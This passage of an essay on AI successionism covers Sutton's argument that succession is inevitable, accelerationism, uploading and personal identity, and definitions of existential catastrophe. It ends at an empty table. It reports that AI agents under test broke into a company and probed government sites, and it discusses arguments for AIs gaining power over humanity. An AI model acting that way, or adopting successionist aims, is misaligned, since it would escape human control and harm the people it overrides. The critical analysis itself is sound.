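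The line Samuel finds in this kind of humanism between curing disease and augmenting the species is less clear than it sounds. A vaccine prevents disease by giving the body a defence that nobody is born with, and a drug that slowed ageing would prevent many diseases while extending life beyond its present limits. A duty to resist dehumanisation would not obviously forbid either. Catholic teaching holds that people have dignity because God made them in his image, so nobody can lose it by being less clever than a machine. Faggella's comparisons of human and artificial powers are therefore irrelevant, but only for those who share this belief.

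Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, wants a humanism without a fixed idea of what a human is. In the Vox interview *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she blames the current distaste for humanity on loneliness, exhaustion and the decay of institutions. She may be right about why successionism appeals to people, but that would not show that the arguments for it are unsound.

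Vallor rejects the older humanism too. Its ideal was a rational individual who determined his own life and needed nobody, which she considers unattainable, undesirable and heavily shaped by assumptions about sex and race. She also does not accept that there is a blueprint for a human being that technology takes us away from, since people have been changing themselves with language, tools and culture from the start. She calls this "autofabrication", or self-making, a term she borrows from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. She says that, as far as we know, no other creature has to get up in the morning and decide whether to live differently or to keep its promises.

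On this view, enhancement is not wrong in itself. That puts Vallor close to the transhumanists who quote Pico della Mirandola on our freedom to shape ourselves. She differs from them in saying that to be human is to depend on a much larger living system, and that our value is inseparable from the value of other living things. Someone with a longer life or a better memory would easily fit that description, but an upload running in a data centre would fit it much less well. Her emphasis on choosing how to live also counts against control succession, even if people were safe and comfortable under it.

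Vallor knows of no principle that makes a machine mind impossible, and she likes the idea of sharing the planet with many more kinds of mind than it has now. But she objects to companies that sell language models as if they were already such minds. When her interviewer asked for a positive vision of the future, she said that survival is a positive vision for a being whose future is under threat.

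## The argument that succession is inevitable

Moral objections to replacing humanity would matter little in practice if nobody could stop machines from taking over. Richard Sutton gives the best-known argument that nobody can. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In "AI Succession", a talk he recorded in 2023 for a conference in Shanghai, he said that people should prepare for succession and not fear it. He gave his reasons in four steps in September 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him:

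1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton called these steps "clear and sure to happen" and concluded that succession is inevitable, either to digital intelligence or to "augmented humans". The second possibility makes his conclusion much milder than it sounds, because it would hold even if people made themselves far more intelligent and stayed in charge, as most transhumanists hope. The slow progress of implants and embryo selection makes machines the more likely successors, but none of the four steps supports that separate forecast.

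### Testing the steps

The second step is probably true, though Sutton has not always been certain of it. In undated slides, he put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 per cent and the chance that it would never arrive at 10 per cent. He may be more confident now, after years of rapid progress.

Researchers may not need to understand intelligence to create it. AI companies already train models whose inner workings they understand poorly. This supports Sutton's forecast but weakens one of his reasons for welcoming succession. He told Patel that the universe has passed through dust, stars and life and is now entering an age of design. Parents make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, he said, whereas designers will understand the minds they make and so can change them. Large language models still fit his description of children better than his description of designed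 minds.

The third step is plausible as a claim about what is possible, since nothing suggests that human intelligence is a natural limit. But Sutton says that we *won't* stop, which is a forecast about what people will choose, so it relies on the first step.

The best evidence for the fourth step is our own history with other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, but they survive only where we let them. Among humans, the link between intelligence and power is much weaker. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were among the cleverest people alive, but politicians and generals decided where to drop it. Sutton could reply that the gap in intelligence between a physicist and a general is tiny compared with the gap between either and a superintelligence, and that even small advantages add up.

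AIs' advantages could add up until humans lost their lead, but humans would not necessarily lose everything. Suppose AIs owned 1 per cent of the world's wealth and increased it by 5 per cent a year, while human wealth grew by 2 per cent. After about 160 years the AIs would own more than half, yet humans would be 23 times richer than when they started. Whether humans could keep that wealth would depend on the AIs respecting their property. The example also assumes that AIs can own things, which no country's law now allows. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued at a University of Toronto event in 2023 that it may be desirable and even necessary to grant advanced AI systems autonomy one day. If AIs need people to grant them autonomy, people can refuse, at least until the systems are strong enough to take it.

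The claim of inevitability depends mostly on the first step. Sutton is right that nobody governs the world, but countries have restricted dangerous technologies without agreeing about much else. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those chemicals had affordable substitutes, though, and AI is expected to bring far more money and military power than they did. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Treaties and pressure have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine but haven't got rid of the weapons.

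Sutton's strongest point is that a ban on superintelligence would have to last indefinitely, because a single failure could allow succession. If a ban had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing every year, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five centuries. But if the risk started at 1 per cent and each year's risk was 2 per cent smaller than the last, the ban would have about a 61 per cent chance of lasting for ever. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that even if the temptation to cheat never fades, succession is inevitable only if people never get much better at resisting it.

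Sutton also argues for the disunity he predicts. In *The future of AI*, the summary of one of his talks, he says we should avoid centralised control motivated by fear and seek decentralised cooperation. There may be good reasons for that, since a world authority strong enough to stop AI research could do great harm. But it means the first step describes a policy he favours as well as an obstacle he has noticed.

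Sutton sometimes suggests that humans have little control to lose. Faggella titled an interview with him "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place", and Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls atomic bombs or nation states. But ordinary people do have some influence because rulers need them to work, pay taxes and fight, and they would lose it if machines could do all three.

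### The attempts to slow down in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their most powerful training runs for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories paused, which made the first step of Sutton's argument look very strong at the time.

In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused again and said it would resume only when it was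 confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). It also shelved a model planned for October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

So companies can stop, even in the middle of a race. But each acted alone and in response to its own problems, and the summer pauses lasted only weeks. Competition, the pressure that Sutton's argument depends on, still limits what they will promise. Earlier in the year Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

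Amodei tried to reduce the pressure in September with an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to do the same, while Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

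On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). These measures supervise development rather than slow it. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he had already said that the United States was not going to put on the brakes, according to the agency's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).

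Trump's refusal is a strong reason to doubt that America will slow down soon. It is poor evidence that America couldn't, because the refusal was a choice, and he or the next president could choose differently. The six companies can evidently meet and sign the same document, but they lack a rule that would bind all of them and their foreign rivals, and a government willing to enforce it.

Sutton could accept all these events as delays, since Amodei wants to slow the work, not abandon it. In November Amodei, Altman and Wang each spoke against a handover to AI, but none of them offered to stop building systems that might cause one. The events of 2026 are therefore evidence against the claim that AI companies are unable to hold back, but hardly any evidence against the prediction that someone will eventually build superintelligence. Even so, a delay of ten or twenty years would give people more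 time to influence the form of any succession.

### Will happen, can't prevent, should welcome

"Succession is inevitable" can express a prediction that AIs will replace humanity, a claim that we can't prevent it, or a kind of approval. A doctor may predict that her patient will keep smoking without thinking that he is unable to quit or that his smoking is good. Similarly, someone could expect AIs to take over because governments will be careless, while believing that more careful governments could prevent it. Even if nobody could prevent it, that wouldn't make it good, just as it isn't good that the sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

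Sutton moves from prediction to approval in the summary of his talk, where he says that we can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". He was more careful with Patel. He said that the outcomes could be good or bad, encouraged people to think positively, and described it as our choice whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but replied that kinship gives us little reason to welcome succession. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He added that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks intended.

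Sutton also said that any change should be voluntary, which fits badly with his claim that succession is inevitable. People can refuse a voluntary change, and if enough of them refused this one, it wouldn't happen. Sutton could mean that individuals should be free to stay out of a transition that humanity as a whole can't avoid. They would then need land, resources and protection, and his four steps give no reason to expect that they would get them.

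"The future of AI is already written", an essay by the AI entrepreneurs Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, argues that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, quotes the essay in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025). The claim may be true for a single company, but it leaves out the option of companies and governments agreeing to go slower together.

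Kulveit thinks many successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable, but then rely on the bold claim that whatever succession we get by doing nothing will be good. For example, believing that a much wiser humanity might choose to hand over power after long reflection is no reason to welcome a handover that a few companies stumbled into while racing each other.

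If succession were inevitable, trying to prevent it would be a waste of effort, and people would do better to influence how it happened. Sutton's advice is sound on this point, but people can prepare for something without embracing it or taking pride in it, as they do when they strengthen their houses against earthquakes.

### The thermodynamic version

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, tries to derive the inevitability of succession from physics. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the movement started in May 2022 with a tweet by Verdon, posting as "Beff Jezos". Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They begin with dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. In their reading, the universe strongly favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy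 that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).

Accelerationists argue that living things spread because they are good at capturing energy. Intelligence helps living things find more of it, and capitalism, in this view, is a larger intelligence that sends resources wherever they help civilisation grow. Since most free energy lies beyond our solar system, they say, minds will have to leave biology behind to reach it. They conclude that they should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

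England's actual theory is more modest. Imagine a film of billiard balls slowing to a stop. It looks absurd in reverse, because the cloth would have to give back the heat that friction put into it and push the balls along. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks showed how much less likely the reversed film is. If a process releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, and k is Boltzmann's constant, then

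P(reverse) / P(forward) = e^(−Q/kT)

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used this relation to compare two states, A and B, that a system might reach from the same starting point while an outside force drives it. Their result is approximately

ln(P_A / P_B) = Δ ln Ω + ln(R_A / R_B) + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. Ω counts the microscopic arrangements that belong to a state. R is the probability of the process running backwards, and it tends to be high when few barriers separate a state from the start. Ψ is the average heat released on the way there, in units of kT, and Φ is a correction for how much that heat varies. So if the first two terms are the same for both states, the system is more likely to end up in the one whose formation releases more heat, more reliably.

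In a simple model of this process, a particle sits in the middle of three hollows. An outside force makes the left-hand hollow and the ridge between it and the middle rise and fall together, while the right-hand side stays still. If the ridge's normal height is 10kT, the particle is about 148 times as likely to hop left as right at the moment in each cycle that most favors a leftward hop. Only the leftward hop releases heat. The particle has "adapted" to the force without copying itself or undergoing natural selection.

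*Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) cites theory and experiments that support this result in a wide range of systems. But the result holds only when the other terms are equal, and those terms can easily matter more. Perunov and colleagues admit that finding the probability of reversal in general requires knowing the rate of every possible change in the system, and anyone who knew those rates could simulate the whole system instead.

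England was also cautious, calling it a "hypothesized mechanism" in his 2015 paper *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*. He warned that a system that has absorbed a lot of energy won't always continue to do so. For example, a loud enough note can shatter a wine glass, and the broken pieces will hardly respond to the next note. In *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, Marsh (2022) describes a simulated chemical reaction from England's group that ended in states less able to absorb energy than earlier ones. Marsh calls the link between the equation and real physical systems "still somewhat controversial".

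Verdon's argument needs the theory to apply to civilisations and to the universe as a whole. Buchanan (2015), in *Dissipate to replicate*, notes that human societies have always used more energy as they grew, which fits England's theory at least roughly. But he answers "Who knows" to the question of whether a general law explains this.

England's equation is harder to apply to the universe. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, points out that the equation describes a system that receives fresh energy from an outside force. The Earth has the sun, but as far as anyone knows the universe has no outside source. Even on a planet, releasing a lot of heat isn't enough to produce life. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but so close to the sun that it receives and releases roughly as much energy, yet it has no life.

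Entropy is also a strange thing to want more of. Black holes contain vastly more of it than all the stars combined. According to the post's calculations, throwing a tank of nutrients into a black hole would produce far more entropy than feeding it to bacteria, however many times they divided. An accelerationist who sincerely wanted to maximise entropy would have no use for civilisation, except perhaps to move matter into black holes.

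Verdon presumably wants intelligence and growth, not entropy for its own sake. He then needs a reason to value them, and physics can't supply one. For most of history, natural causes killed a large share of children before they grew up. Parents were not wrong to resist this, and doctors who reduced the death rate broke no physical law. Nobody needs to promote a tendency that is a true law, and if people can slow a tendency down, they still have to decide whether they should.

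An accelerationist might answer that societies which value growth will outlast the others, so most people will eventually agree with Verdon. But their agreement would not show that he is right. If a cruel empire conquered the world and taught every child that conquest was good, everyone would eventually agree with the empire too.

The *Notes* also tell readers not to worry about successors without consciousness, because these would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. England's equation has terms for heat, barriers and disorder, but none for conscious experience. Conscious minds may compete better, but the physics doesn't support that guess. The argument therefore gives no reassurance to anyone who fears what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland without children", a technologically advanced society with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

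Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulation on the biologist Ronald Fisher's proof that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more among its members. They conclude that governments shouldn't suppress variety by controlling AI. But fitness here means success at reproducing, and a harmful parasite can be very fit in this sense. Valuing variety is also a good reason to keep humans around.

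In a footnote, they credit Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land, a British philosopher who wrote his best-known essays in the 1990s, described capitalism as an artificial intelligence that is assembling itself out of human societies and will eventually leave humanity behind. He makes little attempt to show that this will be good for anyone, so he avoids Verdon's inference that what is likely is right.

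### Why people who build AI might believe it

Kulveit suspects that such ideas spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. Most people who build AI, he writes, know the argument that minds much more powerful than ours would be hard to control, yet they are helping to create such minds and want to think of themselves as good. Some are also sad that machines may make human work and talent obsolete, or find extinction too dreadful to think about. An idea that relieves this tension is more likely to spread than one that doesn't.

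Successionism is extremely good at relieving the tension of doing AI work that might endanger humanity. It lets people see themselves as heroes of cosmic history, and if the outcome is inevitable, nobody is to blame for it. Kulveit says that people assemble successionism from older ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the fight against racism and the thought that AIs are our children. He adds that chatbots now spread milder versions, because a chatbot that claims to be conscious can win a user's affection and help. He also accepts that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. Many people in AI instead tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better if well-intentioned people build advanced AI first.

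The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to support it. He expects the tension to be strongest among people close to the development of advanced AI, which fits Lanier's impression that successionist views are common in the field. But these views would also be common there if people who already liked the idea were more likely to go into AI. One of Kulveit's readers doubted that successionists feel any fear or sadness. They may assume that progress is good and never think seriously about what could go wrong.

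Another reader objected to the whole approach. He wrote that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. He thought the essay should have explained in neutral terms how ideas spread, then argued that successionism is false, and only then discussed why people believe it. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about how beliefs in AI doom spread and has taken notes on them. He said that readers get lost without a concrete case, but conceded that he could have used several.

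The objection is correct about Sutton's argument, because whether his four steps are true doesn't depend on how comforting his colleagues find them. Kulveit recognizes this and lists some direct counter-arguments in an appendix. His explanation is more useful for deciding how much weight to give the many AI experts who seem to take succession for granted. If they would find the belief comforting whether or not it was true, their agreement is very weak evidence for it.

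Successionists explain away their opponents in the same way. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* (2025), Lanier says that some AI researchers think people who favour humans have caught a "mind virus", and that he has heard it said that having children makes people too committed to the human species. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that Sutton, speaking in Shanghai in September 2025, said that certain organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI stoke it. Some of them surely do benefit, since warning about AI can bring grants, attention and the satisfaction of trying to save the world, but the danger could still be as great as they say.

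## What would make a transition a continuation

People who expect some form of succession usually hope that the next civilisation will carry on from ours and not merely come after it. They call its members our descendants, children or heirs, but these words cover very different ties. At least five relations could link humans to later beings:

- Biological descent: the later beings have human ancestors.
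- Gradual change: no stage differs much from the one before.
- Psychological continuity: memories, intentions and character link later beings to particular people alive earlier.
- Cultural inheritance: the later beings learned from our languages, knowledge and art.
- Shared values: they care about roughly what we care about.

Each of these can hold without the other four. Suppose a plague killed everyone, and machines later thawed some human embryos, edited them heavily and raised the children without telling them anything about us. The children would have human ancestors but no other tie to us. Or suppose robots that had learned nothing from people replaced 1 per cent of the population every year. Each year would be much like the last, but after a century nothing human would remain. An upload made in an instant might live for ten thousand years and slowly lose its first language and ideals,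 but a chain of overlapping memories would still connect it to the original person. An AI might read everything humans ever wrote and use it only to make paperclips. Aliens in another galaxy may prize honesty, friendship and music without having heard of us.

Aliens could share our values by coincidence, and we wouldn't call them our continuation, however much we liked them. Psychological continuity, descent and culture are more like links between us and our successors, though the first carries forward particular people and the other two carry forward groups.

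### Parfit's teletransporter

An individual would obviously hope to survive the transition. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examined what survival means by imagining a machine. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of every cell in your body, destroying the body in the process. The record is sent by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. The person who wakes up there remembers your whole life and even has the cut you got while shaving that morning. Some people think you have travelled to Mars, while others think you have died and the person on Mars is someone new who is exactly like you.

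In a later version of the story, a new scanner leaves your body whole but damages your heart, so you have a few days to live. You talk by video to your replica on Mars, who promises to look after your children and finish the book you are writing. He clearly isn't you, because when you pinch yourself he feels nothing. Most people would think your situation almost as bad as ordinary death, but Parfit claims that it is about as good as ordinary survival.

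He thinks so because he believes identity is a less important fact than it seems. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit compares people with nations. A nation's existence consists in a group of people living together in certain ways on some territory. Once you know everything those people did, you have nothing more to discover about whether it is still the same nation. Similarly, a person's existence consists in a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. If surgeons replaced 30, 50 or 70 per cent of your cells with exact duplicates, you would want to know whether the patient who woke up would be you. Parfit thinks that in some of these cases the question has no answer, because he finds it hard to believe that a few extra cells could make the difference. You could still know everything that would happen, and would only have to choose how to describe it.

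The best case for Parfit's view is one in which a person divides. Some people have survived losing half their brain, so suppose you would survive if a surgeon moved one half of yours into a new body. If the surgeon instead moved each half into a different body, two people would wake up with equal claims to be you. They can't both be you, because there are two of them. But it would be strange to call the operation fatal when either half alone would have saved you. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological continuity, and that you can have it even if nobody in the future is identical to you.

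Parfit (1987) admitted that he would find this hard to believe if he were the one dying on Earth. His reluctance is fairly weak evidence against his view, because our fear of death evolved in a world without replicas. But many people want to live longer themselves, not just to have someone carry out their plans, so Parfit's argument can comfort them only if it changes what they want.

This creates a problem for transhumanists, according to *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*. They usually want to become posthuman because they want to go on living, which assumes that identity matters in the ordinary way. But they usually think they could survive an upload because they believe a person is only a pattern, and on that view survival matters less. A transhumanist might reply that someone with plans for the next thousand years has good reason to want a person who will carry them out.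 That is a decent reason to upload, but it is more like a reason to have an heir than a fear of dying.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

An upload can continue someone's life only if it has experiences. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that it could. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. He assumes that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does, and reasons as follows:

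1. Suppose a silicon system could have the same organisation as your brain, down to the behaviour of each neuron, and yet feel nothing.
2. Surgeons could turn your brain into that system by replacing neurons with chips one at a time. Each chip would respond to its neighbours just as the neuron did, so you would behave the same way at every stage.
3. Somewhere along the way, your experience would either vanish suddenly or fade.
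4. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron, or even a few molecules, would make the difference between a rich inner life and none. No basic law of nature that we know of works like that.
5. If it faded, someone at a halfway stage might go to a basketball game and see faint pink where you would see bright red. He would have only a twinge where you would have a throbbing headache. But he would say, and believe, that the red was vivid and the headache terrible.
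6. He would be conscious and perfectly rational but wrong about nearly everything he felt. We know of no conscious being like that.
7. Since both outcomes are implausible, the silicon system would probably be conscious.

A sceptic can reply that the halfway man is not so implausible. The chips make him say and believe the same things whatever he feels, so his confidence is no evidence of what he feels. Some people who are blind from brain damage insist that they can see, so a person can be badly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers can answer that their damage has also impaired their judgement, whereas the halfway man reasons as well as ever. The argument is a good reason to expect that experience would survive the replacement, but, as Chalmers says, it is far from proof.

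The fading qualia argument also covers less than people sometimes suppose. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it could be sound even if every conscious system is made of brain cells, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from doing what neurons do. The argument is also about exact functional copies of brains, so even if it is sound, it doesn't support the idea that language models are conscious.

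Whether the upload would be the same person is a separate question. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines doctors replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave. Each later change is no bigger, so he should still be Dave after a hundred months, when his brain is wholly artificial. Anyone who denies this must say that one small replacement killed him or that he died gradually. But the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, and we don't think this gradually kills us.

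If Dave can survive an upload that takes a hundred months, he can presumably survive one that takes a few hours or a few seconds. Chalmers extends the argument to an instant upload, though he is less sure of that case. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* uses immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later ones, to distinguish gradual uploading from scanning followed by copying. A brain that keeps working while its parts are replaced has this kind of history, but a copy built from a recording does not. Someone who agrees with Parfit will wonder why that should matter if the memories and character are preserved.

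Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate to have a machine destroy his brain and copy it. He expects most doubts to disappear once people meet friends and relatives who have had partial uploads and act normally. They probably would, but the uploads would act normally whether or not anyone had survived, so the loss of doubt would not be evidence of survival.

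### The problem of two copies

Suppose the upload leaves Dave's brain unharmed. Chalmers calls the two resulting people BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave expects to keep Dave's house and friends, and most of us would take his side. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn him into Dave. One answer is that Dave survives as whoever continues him most closely, which would be DigiDave only if BioDave were gone. But then your survival would depend on what happened to someone else. Chalmers thinks optimists about uploading should treat it as a kind of division, in which Dave survives as both.

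The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks the possibility of copying a mind shows that uploading is a form of death. In an extract from her book *Artificial You* (2019), published in Nautilus, she discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, whose hero, Jake Sullivan, has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He looks forward to a new life, but after the scan he is still in the body with the tumour. Schneider concludes that having Jake's mental pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake, because two people now have it. She suggests that he must also follow a continuous path through space and time. The man with the tumour does, but the android doesn't, so she calls it "an unwitting impostor".

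Her condition excludes scanned copies, but it doesn't solve every case of duplication. When the surgeon divides a brain and moves the halves into different bodies, both halves follow continuous paths. Schneider could add that the path must not fork. But then whether you survived in one body would depend on whether the other operation worked, a problem the closest-continuer view also has.

Schneider also worries about gradual merging. In Horgan's interview with her, *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she describes an imaginary product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If a person's mind depends on a working brain, the customer will die somewhere along the way, perhaps without anyone noticing. Schneider still considers herself a transhumanist and would gladly accept slow biological enhancement. After hundreds of years, she might choose a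 change that could end her existence and leave a "descendant" in her place.

Schneider's objection and Chalmers's argument conflict over gradual uploading, and no experiment could settle which is right, because the patient would wake up and report the same thing either way. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive teletransportation, while 31 per cent thought it was death. When Chalmers and David Bourget asked philosophers about uploading in 2020, about 27 per cent chose survival and 54 per cent death.

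Copies would cause practical problems even if Parfit were right. *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater, 2021) argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, and that a person could then have many instances, as a book has many copies. A society of uploads would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one voter should get a thousand votes, and which copies should go to prison for a crime the person committed before being copied.

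Humanity as a whole, though, has never needed psychological continuity to survive. Parents don't have it with their children, and every earlier generation has died. If Schneider is right and everyone uploaded, everyone would die, but their copies would carry on their languages, friendships and unfinished projects. Uploading would be a terrible mistake for the people who died, but it is less clear that humanity would have ended.

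### When a species ends

A species can disappear by dying out without descendants, as the woolly mammoth did, or by evolving into a new species, so that its lineage continues. Palaeontologists call the second pseudoextinction, or phyletic extinction. Many of them think that *Bison antiquus*, a large bison of Ice Age North America, evolved into the smaller bison that live there today. Humanity could also disappear this way. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who says that if our successors evolved into a distinct species, this "would not in and of itself be cause for concern".

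Modern bison evolved so gradually that no calf was the first one, so the boundary between an ancestral species and its descendant is partly a convention. Some biologists follow Willi Hennig in saying that a species ends only when its lineage splits or dies out. By that rule, humanity could change beyond recognition and remain the same species, as long as everyone changed together. But if some people enhanced themselves and stopped having children with the rest, *Homo sapiens* would end, even if the unenhanced people were exactly like us. The rule is useful for drawing family trees, but it doesn't capture what people fear about extinction.

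Writers on existential risk have proposed definitions that better reflect that fear. To compare them, suppose AIs replace humanity and build a flourishing civilisation of conscious minds with friendships, sciences and arts.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to cause the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable future development. AIs that replaced humanity would come from Earth and be intelligent, and their potential would be intact. If they also count as life, the replacement would not be an existential catastrophe by this definition, even if they had murdered everyone to achieve it. Bostrom could still condemn the murders on other grounds.

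Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He adds that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. So by his definition too, the AI civilisation would not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AIs were moral agents.

Torres's book *Human Extinction* (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Replacement by flourishing AIs would be terminal but not final. Torres thinks how bad it would be depends on how it happened. If everyone freely chose not to have children, it need not be bad, but if the AIs killed eight billion people, it would be a catastrophe of the worst kind.

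Other definitions are stricter. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, as Sauchelli reports, defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", so no civilisation of machines could continue it. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne count a loss of autonomy as one way humanity could fail to survive. By their definition, control succession could be an existential catastrophe even if every human lived comfortably. So one person may be building AIs that another wants to stop, even though both think we must prevent an existential catastrophe.

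### Whether an AI could be one of us

Sauchelli, a philosopher at Lingnan University, asks whether some AIs could be "some of us", so that we would not be extinct if they survived. The answer depends on what kind of thing a person is. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism. On their view, an AI running on chips could never be one of us because it is not an organism, and its takeover would threaten us however well it lived afterwards. Others hold that each of us is a mind. If minds like ours need living tissue, an AI on chips still could not be one of us. But if minds need only the right organisation, a conscious AI with the right sort of memories, plans and character might be one of us, perhaps an exceptionally gifted one.

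To show the difficulty with animalism, Sauchelli imagines that the environment suddenly deteriorates, and people can survive only by gradually replacing everything but their nervous systems, or the upper parts of their brains, with machinery. An animalist would have to call this our extinction, even if people later returned to biological bodies, because the original organisms would not have persisted. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree. If so, they should think of themselves as minds, and should stop saying that AI threatens us as members of *Homo sapiens*. On that view, if a mind's existence depends on memory, an event that cut everyone off from their memories could also be an existential catastrophe, even if it left their bodies unharmed.

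But a theory of what each of us is doesn't settle who belongs to "us". If every conscious mind organised like ours is one of us, then so are any aliens in another galaxy who have such minds, and humanity would survive its own destruction as long as they were doing well. To count as "us", AIs must therefore be connected to us as well as resemble us. Psychological continuity won't provide that connection, since a newly trained AI doesn't continue anybody's memories, but cultural inheritance might. When Sauchelli considers a future biological species that evolved from ours, part of the case for counting its members as "us" is that they could appreciate our culture and develop our technology, which an AI could also do.

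Sauchelli doubts that any current AI is one of us, mainly because it is unclear whether a digital system could have our kind of consciousness. But an AI would not need to be one of us to deserve moral consideration, since many animals deserve it without belonging to humanity.

### Small steps and sudden changes

People tend to feel safer about gradual change, as Panickssery does about improving humanity. But Parfit mentions an artist who paints a self-portrait and then repaints it until it shows his father. However slowly he works, he has destroyed the self-portrait by the end.

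Small changes between generations can add up to a large one. Suppose each generation keeps 97 per cent of what the one before it cared about. Hardly anyone would notice the difference between parents and children, but only 54 per cent of the original would be left after 20 generations, and about 5 per cent after 100.

Gradual change can be just as misleading for one person. Parfit imagines a range of operations that replace more and more of his cells with new ones that are less and less like his own. At the far end, surgeons destroy his whole body and make a replica of Greta Garbo, and the replica clearly isn't him. Chalmers thinks that a person survives even a complete overhaul of his mind if each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the last. By that standard, Parfit could survive as Garbo, with all of her memories and none of his own, if the surgeons made the change in tiny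 steps over fifty years. Perhaps he could, but he would have little reason to look forward to becoming her.

A gradual process may still end well, but we have to judge the end state directly, because the size of the steps doesn't determine whether we should want it.

A sudden change, on the other hand, may lose nothing that matters. If a treatment made everyone immune to cancer within a week, it would be one of the biggest changes in human history, and nobody would miss being able to get cancer. If Parfit is right, even having a machine destroy and rebuild your whole body could be harmless.

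The main advantage of a slow transition is that people can notice a mistake and turn back. They lose that advantage if they can't stop, for example because anyone who refuses the next implant will never find work. A slow change that nobody can halt may give people more time to live out their lives, but in the end it is not much safer than a fast one.

### Five transitions compared

The table shows which relations would probably hold between people today and the beings at the end of five possible transitions.

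| Transition | Biological descent | Gradual change | Psychological continuity | Cultural inheritance | Shared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
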